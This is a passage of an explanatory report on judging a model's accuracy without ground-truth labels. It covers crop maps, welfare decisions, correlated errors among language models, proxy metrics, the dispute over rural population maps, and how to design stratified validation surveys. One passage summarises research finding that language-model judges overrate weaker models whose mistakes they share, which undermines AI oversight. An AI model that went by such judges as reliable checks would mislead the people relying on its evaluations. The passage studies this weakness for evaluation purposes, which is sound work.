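p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out. Take three models that are each 80% accurate, with a correlation of 0.4 between every pair. Each pair is wrong together on 10.4% of plots instead of 4%, and agrees on 80.8%. The three-model equations would put all three at 89%.

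A fourth model provides a partial check. Four models give six pairwise agreement rates, from which the buyer estimates only four unknown accuracies. If two of the models are copies, the estimates will contradict each other depending on which three models the buyer uses. But if all four models are 80% accurate and share errors equally, every set of three gives the same wrong estimate of 89%.

The equations also assume that a model is equally accurate on both classes, which is rarely true when one class is rare. Three sesame models that never flag a plot would agree everywhere and appear to be 100% accurate, although they miss all the sesame. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, remove this assumption by using covariances, which measure how far the models' answers move together beyond what their overall flagging rates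 would produce. With answers coded as +1 and −1, the covariance between models i and j is

(1 − b²)(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1).

Here b is the share of positive cases minus the share of negative ones, and π is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each class. The buyer can then calculate b from the covariance among three models at once. From these quantities the buyer can work out each model's recall, the true share of positives and therefore precision, without labels. The method still assumes that the models are independent, now within each class. It also needs far more data for rare classes. The factor 1 − b² is 1 when the classes are evenly split but only 0.08 when 2% of plots are sesame, so sampling noise can easily hide the signal.

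### Raters and diagnostic tests

Medical statisticians worked on this problem long before machine learning researchers did, because many diseases have no test that is always right. A review by Walter and Irwig cites a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the error rates of individual observers from patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority opinion, and estimates each observer's error rates against it. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The method is still commonly used to combine labels from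 several annotators. Jaffe and colleagues caution that the algorithm guarantees only a local optimum, which may not be the best solution.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates without ground truth if the analyst applies both to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population yields a two-by-two table of results with three independent proportions, so the two tables supply six numbers for estimating six unknowns: a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test, and the disease rate in each population. This is a form of latent class analysis, in which the analyst infers a hidden category, here the true disease status, from the pattern of results.

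Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, on 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a sanatorium study in Missouri. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease. It estimated a false negative rate of 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by laboratory culture, the rates were 3.0% for the Mantoux and 3.3% for the Tine.

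The match is good, but it covers only false negatives, and the 362 patients came from the same sanatorium study as the second group. Hui and Walter suggested that it is reasonable to assume independence for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less clear that two skin tests on the arm have unrelated bases.

A ministry could do the same with two crop models in two provinces, if one province grows much more maize than the other. It would have to assume that each model makes the same errors in both provinces, which amounts to assuming that the provinces differ only by label shift. That assumption probably fails if the province with more maize also has larger fields.

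Logical rules about which categories can overlap can add information about accuracy. Platanios and colleagues estimated the accuracy of classifiers that sort phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal". Nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier accepts a phrase as a city and another accepts it as an animal, at least one must be wrong. On four datasets, their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy. Such a rule may not hold for crops, because a maize detector and a bean detector may both be right about a field planted with both.

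### Retraining one model

A vendor with only one model can create others by retraining it with a different random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data. Research found that the disagreement rate between two such models closely matches their error rate, provided that the group of retrained models is well calibrated. This result is called the generalisation disagreement equality.

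For example, suppose that on each plot in some set, 70% of the retrained models answer "maize" and 30% answer "sorghum". If the group is well calibrated, 70% of those plots are maize. A randomly chosen model is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Two randomly chosen models also agree with probability 58%, by the same calculation. But if only half of such plots in the deployment region are maize, accuracy is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 50%, while agreement is still 58%.

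Agreement can also match accuracy by luck. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) shows that, for tasks with two answers, a model's accuracy minus its agreement with a checking model equals the checker's error rate minus twice the rate at which both are wrong. Agreement therefore overestimates accuracy whenever the first model shares more than half of the checker's mistakes.

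### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement that doesn't require calibrated models. Earlier work had shown that if researchers plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks often lie on nearly the same line. The buyer can draw the agreement line without labels, and use it as follows:

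1. Collect at least three neural networks trained for the task on the vendor's data, and measure each one's accuracy on the vendor's labelled test set.
2. For every pair, measure agreement on the vendor's data and on the buyer's unlabelled data.
3. Plot the two agreement rates against each other, with one point per pair, and fit a straight line. The fit uses a probit scale, which stretches out percentages near 0 and 100.
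4. If the points lie close to the line, use it to convert each network's accuracy on the vendor's data into an estimate for the buyer's.

On the FMoW-WILDS satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121, and the accuracy line had a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163. For a network with 80% accuracy on familiar images, the agreement line predicts 75% accuracy on shifted images, and the accuracy line predicts 74%.

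Baek and colleagues tested the idea on more than 20 benchmarks and hundreds of networks. A refined version, which also uses each network's own agreement rates on the new data, had an average error of 1.3 points on the satellite images, compared with 1.5 for ATC, the threshold method described earlier, and 9.0 for plain agreement. The networks can also be copies of a single network saved at intervals during training, which gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests.

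The agreement line fit poorly on two of the eight shifts that the paper examines most closely, one involving tissue images from different hospitals and the other wildlife camera photographs from new places. It explained only 23% and 42% of the variation on these shifts, against at least 97% on the other six, and the estimates were off by about 5 points. A buyer could have seen the scatter in the agreement rates and distrusted the estimates, which is an advantage over methods that return a number without any such warning. For random forests and other models that aren't neural networks, however, the agreement line did not match the accuracy line.

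A straight agreement line still does not prove accuracy. Agreement depends only on the images and the models, so any two models would agree equally often in all three green-pixel regions, even though one model's accuracy ranged from 69% to 93% across them.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the method to models made by lightly adapting one large pretrained model. Because such models tend to resemble each other, the experimenters tried three ways of making them differ: changing the random starting values of the final layer, shuffling the training data, and training on different subsets. Only the first reliably produced matching lines. With the other two, the models agreed almost as often on the new data as on the old, so the method would have underestimated the drop in accuracy. On images with artificial corruptions, the average error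 in estimated accuracy was 15% of the true accuracy with different starting values and 36% to 37% with the other two approaches.

With suitably varied models, estimates for question-answering in new domains were mostly within 2% to 7% of the true score. On satellite images, the simple version of the method was off by 7% and the refined version by 14%. These comparisons exclude shifts where the agreement points did not fall close to a line. The method also failed on pretrained models not adapted to the task, and the paper warns against using it as the only signal of performance.

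### How independent current models are

A buyer might instead use models from different companies, or use a general-purpose language model to judge the vendor's answers. Most evidence on whether such systems err independently comes from language models, and it suggests that their errors are correlated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. On the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A buyer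 could easily have taken these for independent models, but when both were wrong they behaved almost like the two copies in the example above.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities grow. They used a different measure, which adjusts for the agreement that accurate models reach simply by being right. They also studied language models as judges, marking other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues likewise found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they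 accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A buyer who relies on such a judge may therefore overrate a poor product.

Panels of judges help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of k members with average correlation φ is

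k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which here gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's algorithm and other ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gaps that Kohli measured across four datasets. The items included many on which people themselves disagreed, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

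Models' errors are also correlated in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

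Even measuring the correlation between pairs of models may not show how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The size of this gap is uncertain because 5.2% is only 17 problems, and mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

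Choosing models from different families may not do much to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read truth judgements from the internal activity of 15 language models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the classifiers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both classifiers in a pair still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs within a family. With a second type of classifier, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Individual error rates mattered more than family, so a buyer may gain more from a more accurate checker than from one in a different family.

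Agreement among one model's repeated answers is even weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between independent models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, with each model answering each question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a hard science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

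Crop models differ from language models, so these correlations may not carry over. But two crop-mapping vendors that trained on the same labels, adapted the same pretrained model or used images from the same cloudy dates have obvious reasons to share errors. A buyer can ask vendors about all three before treating their maps as independent evidence.

### Minimum error rates without independence

Disagreement supports a weaker conclusion that holds whether or not errors are independent. If two models disagree on 26% of plots, at least one of them is wrong on each of those plots. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 26%, so at least one model is wrong on 13% or more. This bound holds under any distribution shift and for any number of classes. A buyer can use it to challenge a vendor's claim of 95% accuracy if there is good reason to trust the other model's accuracy, or if two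 vendors both make that claim. Comparing existing maps can therefore be worthwhile, and a later section covers how far eleven cropland maps agree.

For language models, contradictions give another minimum for the shared error rate. Gorbett and colleagues put pairs of opposite statements to two models separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error, whichever statement is true. Suppose that, over 100 pairs, both models accept the false statement in 10 and also accept the true one in 6 of those. The contradictions show a shared error rate of at least 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which looks exactly like a correct answer. A welfare office could run the same test on a model that reads household files, asking in separate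 questions whether a household's income is above the limit and whether it is below.

Both minimums can be zero even when the models share many errors. In Kohli's test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9% of them. A ministry that sends inspectors only to plots where its models disagree will never find these shared errors, so it also needs to inspect a random sample of the plots where they agree.

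## Proxy metrics and outside records

Comparing models that share mistakes cannot reveal those mistakes, so a buyer may look for other evidence. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of accuracy because people expect the two to move together. Examples include the distance between a new region's inputs and the training data, and the gap between a map's total and the census total. Records that organisations already keep, such as appeal files, can also provide evidence about a model's answers. Both kinds of evidence usually cost less than a survey, but they track accuracy only under certain conditions, some of which the buyer cannot check.

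### Distance from the training data

Models tend to do worse on cases unlike any they learned from. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, built a measure for maps on this idea, the dissimilarity index. It needs the model, its training data and the inputs for the new area, but no labels from there:

1. Rescale each input variable, such as rainfall or temperature, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training data.
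2. Multiply each variable by its importance in the model, so that variables the model hardly uses add little to the distance.
3. For a new location k, find the distance d_k to the nearest training point.
4. Divide by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training points: DI_k = d_k / d̄.

An index of 0 means the location has exactly the same inputs as some training point. In Meyer and Pebesma's illustration, the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 1.07.

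They set a cut-off for the index using cross-validation, in which a developer splits the training data into parts, called folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. They calculate the index of every training point relative to the nearest point outside its fold, and use the 95th percentile of these values as the cut-off. Locations at or below the cut-off form the area of applicability, where the error measured in cross-validation should hold on average.

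Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile after 972 simulations. In each, they invented an outcome for all of Europe from climate variables, trained a model on 25 to 100 sampled points, and compared its predictions with the invented outcome. Inside the area of applicability, the true error differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. In one case with an outcome between 0 and 1, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

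Current practice often uses a different cut-off. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026), which maps forests in the Carpathians, uses the largest index among the training points after removing outliers. Meyer and Pebesma had listed as a weakness that a single isolated training point can bring a location inside the area. To address this, the software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also counts the training points within the cut-off distance.

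The area of applicability depends on how the vendor split its data. Meyer and Pebesma simulated training points in tight clusters, like a field team sampling ten plots around each village. Random folds gave an error of 0.021, because nearly every test point had a close neighbour in the training data. Holding out whole clusters gave 0.039. Each figure was about right inside its area, but the area for the random folds was much smaller. A buyer who receives a high accuracy figure should therefore ask for the map of where it applies.

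Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, found the same pattern with simulated forest biomass in the Amazon basin. When they applied the model to a region with no training points, every form of cross-validation they tried overestimated its accuracy. The estimates were closer to the true accuracy when they included only predictions inside the area of applicability. They still regard all such estimates as proxies, because only a probability sample from the mapped area gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy.

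In Meyer and Pebesma's simulations, the outcome depended on climate in the same way everywhere in Europe, which may not be true of real regions. The simulations therefore tested the index under covariate shift. In the wetland example, every pixel looks like one from the vendor's site, so its index would be 0. The whole region would fall inside the area of applicability, although the model is right on only 69% of it.

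The index also tracks error less closely on real data. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) estimates the trade passing through ports from satellite images and port characteristics. It repeatedly trains the model on half of the US ports and compares the index with the error on the other half. The correlation between index and error was 0.71 in the simulated case. For the ports, the average rank correlation was 0.25 (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical ordering), and the correlation was positive in 56 of 60 splits. The paper then applies the model to Russia, which publishes no trade statistics for individual ports. None of the 35 Russian ports had a higher index than the most unusual US port, but 33 were in the top quarter of the US range. This is a reason to expect larger errors in Russia than the typical US error, which was a factor of 2.9, but it gives no estimate of how much larger.

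Other measures of distance have a mixed record for the same reason. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a study of models that explain images through named concepts, trained a classifier to tell the original data from the new data and treated the two sets as further apart the more easily it could do so. This distance correlated above 0.9 with the models' errors, but the experiment was about covariate shift. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that common distance measures did not reliably predict changes in accuracy on natural shifts, and that the difference of confidences was more informative.

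Input shifts of the same size can accompany opposite changes in accuracy. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists three tasks on business data in which the inputs had shifted by the same amount, 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell by 8.7 points in one task and rose by 13.1 and 63.4 points in the others. Accuracy can rise after a shift if the new data contain more of the common classes, which are easier to guess.

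A vendor may offer good results from other unfamiliar places instead of a distance. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (Goyal, Sar and colleagues, 2026) tested crop models built on AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind product that summarises a year of observations of each location in 64 numbers. AlphaEarth models trained on four US counties and tested on a fifth had an average F1 across crops of 0.82, compared with 0.37 to 0.45 for small sets of hand-designed features. When moved between the United States and India without local labels, the AlphaEarth models kept 16% to 28% of their accuracy, while models based on seasonal greenness kept 60% to 93%. A buyer in India who chose features by their results in the held-out US counties would have picked the ones that transferred worse. The US counties differed from one another in climate and crops, but their fields were all far larger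 than the Indian ones, half of which covered less than 0.15 hectares.

### Official totals

A ministry with no field records may still have a census figure for the area planted with a crop. Comparing that figure with the crop map's total gives an upper limit on how accurate the map can be.

Let q be the share of land that the model flags, p the true share, and t the share that is both flagged and truly the crop. The model wrongly flags q − t and misses p − t, so

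accuracy = 1 − (q − t) − (p − t) = 1 − p − q + 2t.

The totals do not reveal t. It can't be larger than the smaller of p and q, and it can't be below zero or below p + q − 1, because the two areas have to fit on the same land. Putting these limits into the formula gives

|p + q − 1| ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |p − q|.

If a map shows 30% cropland and the census gives 20%, the map's accuracy could be anything from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if the map includes all the true cropland and also labels some other land as cropland, and 50% if none of the mapped cropland is really cropland.

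| Share on the map | True share | Possible accuracy | Possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 50% to 90% | 0% to 67% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 40% | 15% (the wetland region) | 45% to 75% | 0% to 38% |
| 3% | 2% (the sesame ministry) | 95% to 99% | 0% to 67% |

A large gap between the map's crop total and the outside record can refute a vendor's accuracy claim. In the wetland region, a reliable crop total would rule out the 93% accuracy estimated under covariate shift. Matching totals are weaker evidence, because the map could have the right amount of cropland in the wrong places. For a rare crop, the totals put narrow limits on overall accuracy but leave precision almost unknown.

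Totals for smaller areas are more informative. Suppose the 30% and 20% are averages over two districts of equal size. The map shows 50% cropland in the north and 10% in the south, while the census gives 10% and 30%. Accuracy is then between 40% and 60% in the north and between 60% and 80% in the south, so overall accuracy is at most 70%. The limit from the national totals was 90% because the map's excess in the north partly cancelled its shortfall in the south.

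The calculation assumes that the official total is right and measures the same thing as the map. A census may be ten years old, or it may count harvested area, so that a field with two harvests a year counts twice. If the ministry trusts its 20% only to within 5 points, the range of possible accuracy in the first example widens to between 45% and 95%. The ministry should also ask whether the vendor adjusted the map to the official total. If so, the two figures will match even if the map is wrong about many individual fields.

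### Complaints and appeals

People who receive a wrong decision sometimes report it. Investigating their complaints can establish the correct answer in individual cases, if the investigator has better evidence than the model had. But the number of complaints depends on how likely people are to complain as well as on how many errors the model makes.

Suppose a welfare office uses a model to refuse 4,000 applicants, of whom 400 appeal and 240 win. Even if every appeal reached the correct verdict, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 6%, if everyone who didn't appeal was correctly refused, to 96%, if they were all wrongly refused. The 60% success rate among appeals can't be applied to all refusals, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal.

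Two very different models could produce this same record:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that were wrong | 1,000 (25%) | 2,000 (50%) |
| Wrongly refused people who appealed | 240 (24%) | 240 (12%) |
| Correctly refused people who appealed | 160 (5%) | 160 (8%) |
| Appeals won | 240 of 400 | 240 of 400 |

Model B makes twice as many wrong refusals, but its applicants are less likely to appeal, perhaps because they live further from an office or don't know that they can. Comparing appeal rates between districts, or before and after a model update, therefore works only if wrongly refused applicants are equally likely to appeal in both cases. Appeals could fall because the predictions improved or because the deadline for appealing was shortened.

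Complaints also cover only errors that hurt the people who could report them. Some of the 6,000 applicants the model accepted may have incomes above the limit, and they have no reason to report it. Similarly, a farmer who loses a subsidy because a crop map missed a field may object, but few people would object to a payment for a field that doesn't exist.

The appeal process may not test the prediction. Many welfare programmes use a proxy means test, a formula or model that predicts a household's income or consumption from traits such as its roof material. If the appeals officer checks only whether the roof was recorded correctly, a household can lose its appeal even though the formula badly overestimated its income, and the office would then count the refusal as correct.

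Confirmed complaints still give a minimum count of the model's errors, and a buyer can combine them with other checks. Suppose inspectors visit the 30 plots that the sesame model flagged and confirm 12. Three other farmers then complain that the map missed their sesame, and visits show they are right. The region has at least 15 sesame plots, so the model's recall is at most 12 out of 15, or 80%. The true recall in that example was 60%, because five other missed growers never complained.

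### Records made for another purpose

Businesses and public bodies also record facts that a model tries to predict. A sesame cooperative, for example, keeps a list of farms that sold it sesame. If the model flagged eight of the ten plots on the list, its recall for those plots is 80%. Recall for the whole region could be lower if the cooperative buys mainly from large farms, whose fields are easier to see from space.

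An outside record tracks accuracy only if it refers to the same place, date and category as the model's answer. Whether a case appears in the record must also be unrelated to whether the model gets it right, which is hard to establish when the cases weren't drawn at random. Researchers are debating these conditions for population maps, where the record is a count of people displaced by dams.

### The dispute over gridded population maps

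Gridded population datasets divide the land into small squares and estimate how many people live in each. Producers mostly start from census counts for larger areas and spread the people over the squares, often using clues such as buildings and night-time lights. Governments and aid agencies use these datasets where they have no local figures.

Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, checked five of these datasets against an unusual source. National dam authorities report to an international register how many people each project displaced. The team matched 307 rural projects in 35 countries with satellite-based outlines of their reservoirs. For each site, they took population maps dated five to nine years before the dam's completion and added up the people inside the outline. The outlines were on average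 18.8% smaller than the reported reservoir areas, so the team multiplied every map total by 1.23. The measure of bias was

(total people on the maps − total people reported) / total people reported.

In this comparison, WorldPop underestimated the rural population by 53%, GWP by 65%, GRUMP by 67%, LandScan by 68% and GHS-POP by 84%. Láng-Ritter and colleagues concluded that even the best dataset underestimates the rural population by half, and suggested that censuses may miss more rural people than experts had assumed.

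Not every one of these figures draws on all 307 sites, because only GHS-POP has maps for every year in the sample. The results for WorldPop, GWP and LandScan are based on 63 sites, 39 of them in China, according to the country table in the supplement by Láng-Ritter and colleagues. Aalto University's *“Significant proportion” of world’s rural population missing from global estimates, says study* reports that the 2010 maps, the most accurate, missed 32% to 77% of rural people. Only six sites have 2010 as their map year.

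Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted?*, objected to the timing, the percentages and the choice of places. They write that the project at Brombachsee in Germany took almost 30 years, and that the authorities bought the settlements soon after it started. A map made less than ten years before completion could correctly show an empty valley and still count as an underestimate. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had repeated their analysis with maps from 10 to 14 years before completion and got similar results for most datasets. This suggests that a few years' difference in timing is not the main cause of the underestimates, but it does not settle cases like Brombachsee.

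The objection to percentages is that they exaggerate errors in small counts. Roughly 13 people lived at the site of another German reservoir, so a map that showed seven would be wrong by nearly half. This matters for the study's country figures, some of which come from one or two sites, and for its measure of how widely errors vary. It hardly affects the headline numbers, because the study adds up all the people before calculating a percentage.

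That method has the opposite weakness, since a few large reservoirs can dominate the result. One site accounts for 900,000 people, about a quarter of the sample. Moving the map dates back changed LandScan's bias from −68% to −42%, mostly because one large reservoir dropped out. Koebe and colleagues point to an even larger effect from China, which has 203 of the 307 sites. Without the Chinese sites, GRUMP's bias shrinks from −67% to −12%, while WorldPop's grows from −53% to −71%. The finding that the maps show too few people still holds, but the advice to prefer WorldPop for large-scale work does not look reliable.

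In a separate *Reply to* the study, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues (2025), a team that includes producers of the datasets, argue that it counts misplaced people as missing. The models treat lakes and rivers as unchanging. If a map of the population in 2000 uses a water layer made after a reservoir filled in 2008, the model will treat the valley as water and move its inhabitants to nearby land. The map will then show too few people in the valley even if the census counted everyone there.

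The objection is serious because it links the record to the error. A journal reviewer had already warned that the study "does overreach on its conclusions" about rural areas as a whole (*Peer Review File*, 2025). Láng-Ritter and colleagues answered that the villagers lived at the sites before any reservoir existed, so the sites were not a special case. They also added a paragraph acknowledging that their sites are not a statistically representative sample. However, if a dataset applies recent water layers to earlier years, the future reservoir does affect the earlier map.

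WorldPop, the University of Southampton group behind one of the datasets, summarises two further results from the reply. The differences between the datasets largely disappear when the analysis extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs, and displacement by reservoirs affects only 1.2% to 1.9% of the world's rural population. The first result is consistent with the models putting people in slightly different places. But it compares the datasets with one another rather than with the resettlement counts, and all of them depend on censuses, so they could agree on the wrong total if a census missed a village. The second result means that errors from reservoir displacement concern a small share of the rural population, but it does not measure errors in other rural areas.

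There are reasons to expect some errors there too. Láng-Ritter and colleagues cite a test in which the building layer used by GHS-POP detected only about 4% of rural buildings. *Addressing bias in national population density models*, a study of rural Senegal, warns that where villages have no electricity, night-time lights bias population models towards cities. Koebe and colleagues agree that models often assign people from small settlements to the nearest larger one. None of this shows that the people are missing from the national count. Láng-Ritter and colleagues mostly used versions of GWP, GRUMP and WorldPop that the producers had adjusted to United Nations national totals, and these did only slightly better at the dam sites than the unadjusted versions. As with a crop map, a population map can match an official total and still put people in the wrong squares.

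On 24 November 2026, the original researchers added a note to the Aalto University article. They concede that the study does not estimate any effect on the world's total population, and that people whom the maps put in the wrong place may still have been counted. They do not withdraw the finding that the maps were wrong at the dam sites.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. At most of the sites, all five datasets placed far fewer people than the dam authorities reported. Somebody who uses such a map to plan the evacuation of a single valley should expect large errors, even if the map has only misplaced the missing villagers by five kilometres. But the counts can't show that half of the world's rural population is missing from the maps. Koebe and colleagues calculate that applying the study's figures to the whole rural population would imply 1 to 2.6 billion uncounted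 people, and the dam records cover only places that were flooded.

Láng-Ritter and colleagues suggest repeating the test with people displaced by surface mines. Mines would avoid the problem with water layers, but they also destroy buildings, so the models cannot detect those buildings in later images. Household counts from villages that are still standing would avoid both problems.

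## Designing a validation survey

Visiting a random sample of cases gives a buyer correct answers from the deployment region, which none of the evidence described so far can supply. A few visits can also reveal large differences in accuracy. In the green-pixel example, the same images were compatible with an accuracy of 93%, 90% or 69%. Visits to 20 randomly chosen green pixels would find about 18 crop fields if 90% of green pixels are crop, but about six if most are wetland grass. Telling 93% from 90% would take more than a thousand visits, but a buyer may not care about a difference that small.

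The visits must form a probability sample, in which every case has a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. A random number generator makes the selection, so the buyer does not have to assume anything about the type of distribution shift. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, attributes the validity of an assessment based on such a sample to the random selection, not to any model. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) adds that the result holds for any prediction model, regardless of where its training data came from.

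Map makers have written down the procedure in the most detail. *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014) sets out steps that many later studies follow and that also work for households. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) updates them for the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, which coordinates the work of space agencies. The updated protocol treats a map without an accuracy assessment as an untested hypothesis, and recommends that map makers reserve at least 30% of the project budget for the assessment.

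### Population, frame and unit

Designing the survey starts with defining the population, which is every case the result should describe. For a crop map, this is all the land in the deployment region in a particular season. For an income model, it might be every household that applied for a benefit this year, in which case the result will not cover eligible households that never applied.

The buyer then needs a sampling frame, a way of reaching every member of the population. A welfare office can use its list of applicants. A ministry can lay a grid over the region or generate random coordinates. Lists are convenient but can leave out part of the population. Senegal's annual farm survey draws its sample from a list of 526,000 farm holdings and covers about 0.4% of them, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Gap Analysis and Solutions on EO Requirements and Field Data Collection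 Protocols* (2025). The survey records crops but not other land, so the team that used it to make a cropland map had to collect non-crop examples from images. A ministry that checked a cropland map against such a survey could find farms the map missed, but not pastures the map wrongly labelled as cropland.

The sampling unit should normally match what the model labels, such as a pixel, a plot or a household. Tyukavina and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of comparing the main class in a block of pixels on the ground with the block's main class on the map. This measures the accuracy of a coarser map than the one the buyer will use.

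Surveyors can pick units purely at random or on a regular grid with a random starting point. A grid spreads the visits evenly and usually gives more precise results. But there is no unbiased formula for its margin of error (the usual ones tend to overstate it), and adding a few points later breaks the even spacing. Olofsson and colleagues generally recommend random selection but consider a grid nearly always acceptable.

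### Strata and weights: 400 points worked through

Both guides recommend stratified random sampling as a general-purpose design. The buyer divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The easiest strata to use are the model's own outputs, such as flagged and unflagged land. Basing the strata on the map under test affects the precision of the estimates but does not bias them, as long as the draw within each stratum is random and the analysis weights each stratum by its true size.

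Suppose a map flags 10% of a region as cropland. The ministry draws 200 random points from the flagged land and 200 from the rest, and field teams visit all 400.

| | Flagged as cropland | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the region | 10% | 90% |
| Points visited | 200 | 200 |
| Points where the team found crops | 140 | 10 |
| Share of the region that each point represents | 0.05% | 0.45% |
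| Estimated share of the region: crop | 7% | 4.5% |
| Estimated share of the region: not crop | 3% | 85.5% |

Precision depends only on the flagged points, and 140 of those 200 are crops, so it is 70%. Recall and overall accuracy depend on both strata. Crops cover 11.5% of the region, with 7% in flagged land and 4.5% in unflagged land, so recall is 7/11.5, or 61%. The map is correct on the 7% that is flagged and has crops and the 85.5% that is unflagged and has none, so its accuracy is 92.5%.

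If the ministry ignored the weights, it would report an accuracy of 82.5% (330 correct points out of 400), which is too low because half of the points come from the tenth of the region where the map has the highest error rate. It would also report a recall of 93% (140 out of 150), which is far too high, and estimate that crops cover 37.5% of the region.

The ministry also needs to know how far chance might have moved these figures. For overall accuracy, the formulas are

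accuracy = Σ W_h a_h

variance = Σ W_h² a_h(1 − a_h) / (n_h − 1),

where W_h is the share of the region in stratum h, a_h is the share of its points that the map labels correctly, and n_h is the number of points. The variance here is 0.1² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 199 + 0.9² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 199, or 0.000204. Its square root, the standard error, is 1.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 2.8 points, so accuracy lies between about 89.7% and 95.3%. The share of land under crops has the same margin, 11.5% plus or minus 2.8 points. The map's own figure of 10% is inside that interval, so this survey does not show that the map's total is wrong.

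The margin for precision is 6.4 points. For recall, the formula from Olofsson and colleagues gives a margin of 14.6 points, so recall could be anywhere from 46% to 75%. Recall is so uncertain because it depends heavily on the 10 crop points the teams found on unflagged land, each representing nine times as much land as a flagged point. If the teams had found 5, the estimate would have been 76%, and if they had found 15, 51%. The model's predictions can narrow such intervals without more visits, as a later section explains.

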